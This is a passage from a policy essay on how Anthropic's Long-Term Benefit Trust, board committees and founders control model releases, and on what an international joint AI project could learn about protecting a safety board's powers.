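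One weakness of letting employees settle the dispute is that many own shares that could lose value if the company withheld a model. In 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board. But employees can also favour caution. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A joint project should probably not give its staff a deciding vote, since they would have even more reason than the member states to want the next model.

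The trust may also lack the knowledge to judge a safety case. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety among the trustees' fields, but in October the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Bernanke. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees have some technical ability, since Stubbs advises the American government on national security. But they would need expert staff, as the members of an AI board would.

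### Who approves a release at Anthropic

The trust does not normally approve releases. The filing denies it any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) sets out who does what:

1. Before each release, a team of specialists tests whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks.
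2. The company decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, restrict access or withhold it from general use.
3. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that follow from it are acceptable.
4. A safety and risk committee of the board helps to oversee all this.

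Anthropic has given the job of Responsible Scaling Officer to two of its co-founders, first Sam McCandlish and then, in 2024, Jared Kaplan. In October 2026 the safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the first Trump White House. The trust chose both of them. Narasimhan has useful experience of how regulators judge new drugs, but neither man has built AI models.

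To stop an ordinary release that the chief executive supported, the trustees would first have to find out about it in time. They could then try to persuade the directors, or replace up to three of them and hope that a fourth agreed. The new majority would have to either order the chief executive to wait or appoint a new one. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board. Even if they could, the model might be in use before they finished. Trustees can change a company's direction over several years by choosing its directors, but this is too slow to stop a particular model.

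Anthropic's policy makes an important exception when a risk report relies heavily on the argument that the company's models add relatively little risk, given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the report.

This kind of argument deserves extra scrutiny because every company can make it. Suppose eight developers each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Together they add about four points, yet each can truthfully say it is responsible for only an eighth of the danger. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants any such limits to cover the whole industry. If he is right, the company may need to rely on the argument fairly often.

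If a joint project had rivals, members who wanted to hurry would make the same argument. The project's charter could include the same exception, with the expert board judging how dangerous the model is, leaving rivals aside. The member states would judge whether rivals would build something similar, since their intelligence services are better placed to know. The board and the member states would both have to approve any run whose safety case relied on rivals building a similar model. The board could decide on other runs alone.

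The weak point is deciding when the exception applies. A chief executive who wants to avoid a vote could describe the comparison with rivals as a minor part of the report. Sharma asks who makes sure that Anthropic gets the required approvals before it proceeds. In a joint project, the board should decide whether a safety case relies on such a comparison, rather than leave that decision to the people who wrote the case.

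### Could shareholders undo the trust?

Critics worried about the trust long before the share sale. When Anthropic created the trust, it let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and planned to raise the required majority over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). The trust's designers saw this as a failsafe in case the trustees acted badly. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders might use it to remove a restraint they disliked. Outsiders couldn't tell how hard that would be because the trust agreement was secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described its terms as undisclosed four days before Anthropic filed the agreement.

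The documents now available make a revolt by outside investors look less likely. Amazon and Google, two of the largest, mostly hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them. Holders of ordinary shares together have 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so they cannot reach a majority without the founders. Before the sale, the company's charter also gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, and converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent, as loops found.

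The founders are a more serious threat to the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule it. That fits the rule for the trust's fourth seat, which the trust cannot fill if the nominating committee and the employees both oppose its choice.

The founders would also hold a large portion of the votes whenever their special share counted. The table illustrates how many of the remaining votes they would need to reach different majorities.

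| Majority required | Share of the remaining votes that the founders would need |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| Three-quarters | 50% |
| 85 per cent | 70% |

Some of those votes would come from the founders' own ordinary shares. Requiring three-quarters of the votes is therefore less strict than it sounds, because the founders need only half of everyone else's votes. If the rule left out their special share, they would need three-quarters of everyone else's votes.

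The same is true of a joint project in which one country has about half the votes. This is another reason to require a fixed share of votes from the other members, as the original Intelsat did.

According to the filing, the founders are the people most likely to protect the company's mission. They set up the trust, and each has promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. If that view is right, their votes protect the trust from investors who care only about profit. But the trust then adds little while the founders remain, because it can restrain them only as far as they allow. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

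### Taking the trust to court

A court can enforce a trust agreement if someone has the right to sue. Sharma found that the trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' special share have that right. Other shareholders have it only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares continuously for a year, and they must keep that much until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares that belong to trustees.

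This is a very high bar. Reuters expected Anthropic to be worth $1.5 trillion. If ordinary voting shares make up at least half of that value, 10 per cent of them would be worth at least $75 billion. Someone who bought shares on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026, could not use them to sue until late 2027, and by then the model at issue would probably be out of date.

The bar exists for a sensible reason, since a company with millions of shareholders could otherwise face a lawsuit after every decision. But if the founders and management broke the agreement together, only the trustees and a few very large investors could enforce it against them. Sharma notes that shareholders who do not qualify may have other legal remedies.

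OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in this respect because the attorneys general neither own shares in OpenAI nor work for it, so they can act even if everyone inside the company agrees to ignore the committee. But they are elected politicians, and a state that earns a lot of tax from AI companies may not want to sue one.

A joint project also needs someone outside the dispute who can start a case. Any single member state, however small its contribution, should be able to take a breach of the board's powers to the tribunal, and so should the board itself. A rule like Anthropic's would leave most of the smaller founders of an "Intelsat for AGI" without a remedy.

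### Shareholders and governments

The owners of an AI company and the member states of a joint project both fund the body that restrains them, and both can later regret it. They differ mainly in what happens when they disobey that body.

If Anthropic's founders ignored the trust's choice of director and appointed their own, a Delaware court could declare the appointment invalid. Banks, auditors and the stock exchange would then refuse to deal with the wrong board. A judge can fine people who defy a court order and eventually jail them. No court has this kind of power over a government. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have agreed to its jurisdiction, and it relies on the Security Council to enforce its judgments.

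The European Union's Court of Justice comes closest. In May 2021 it ordered Poland to stop mining coal at Turów, near the Czech border, while it considered a Czech complaint about the mine's effect on groundwater. Poland kept mining, and in September the court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted nearly €70 million from the money it owed Poland. The mine never stopped, and the two countries settled their dispute in February 2022.

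A similar penalty would be far too small for AI. Leaving a €10 billion cluster idle wastes about €5.5 million a day, so a government would save money by paying €500,000 a day to keep it running. The members of a joint project could do more by withholding benefits than by collecting fines. For example, the charter could suspend a disobedient member's votes and its access to the project's models until it complied. This would be a weak threat against the host state, which has the computers.

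EFAI could protect a safety board's powers better than most joint projects could, because all its member states already accept the Court of Justice's authority. If they put those powers into EU law, the court could enforce them. A project that included the United States or Japan would have to create a tribunal, and its members might not obey it.

Governments also keep more control over their money than shareholders do. An investor who dislikes a decision by Anthropic can sell the shares, but the company keeps the money it raised by issuing them. Mowshowitz puts the amount raised at $141 billion, of which Anthropic still had $131 billion. Most governments would fund a joint project from annual budgets, and each could threaten to withhold next year's contribution if the board refused a request. Funding each stage in advance, as with the board's own budget, would weaken that threat.

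Even so, companies are not always better protected than states. OpenAI's directors had the law on their side in 2023 but still lost within four days because staff and investors could move elsewhere. A court that confirms directors' authority cannot make researchers work for them. An expert board in a joint project would have the same weakness, and would also have no court to confirm its authority.

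### A refusal that management opposes

No safety committee or trust at a leading AI company is publicly known to have kept a finished model off the market for months when management wanted to release it. OpenAI's directors fought management in 2023 over the chief executive, not a model. When OpenAI held models back in 2026, management may have agreed. The trust's power to approve risk reports is also untested in a serious dispute.

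Sharma suggests that before each launch, a company work out what a refusal would cost by asking its finance chief to calculate the effects of a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue, what the company has promised customers and how managers' pay would change. The right to order a delay has little value if using it would cause a financial crisis.

A rough version of this calculation is possible for Anthropic. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, an increase of 45 per cent in three months. Suppose that revenue would grow at the same rate again, but that withholding a new model kept it flat for one quarter. The company would lose

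0.45 × 16.8 ≈ $7.6 billion

in sales. That is a great deal of money, but only about 6 per cent of the cash it had. Its competitors might also win customers who never came back, which would make the true cost higher.

The contracts could matter more than the lost sales. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A delay that made Anthropic miss a target might put at risk about four times as much money as the company lost in sales. Google could influence the decision without a vote or a board seat, because the directors would know what a refusal could cost.

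Private investors and chip suppliers may well ask a joint project for similar terms. The member states should see these contracts before signing the charter and make sure that a refusal by the board would not count as a failure to deliver.
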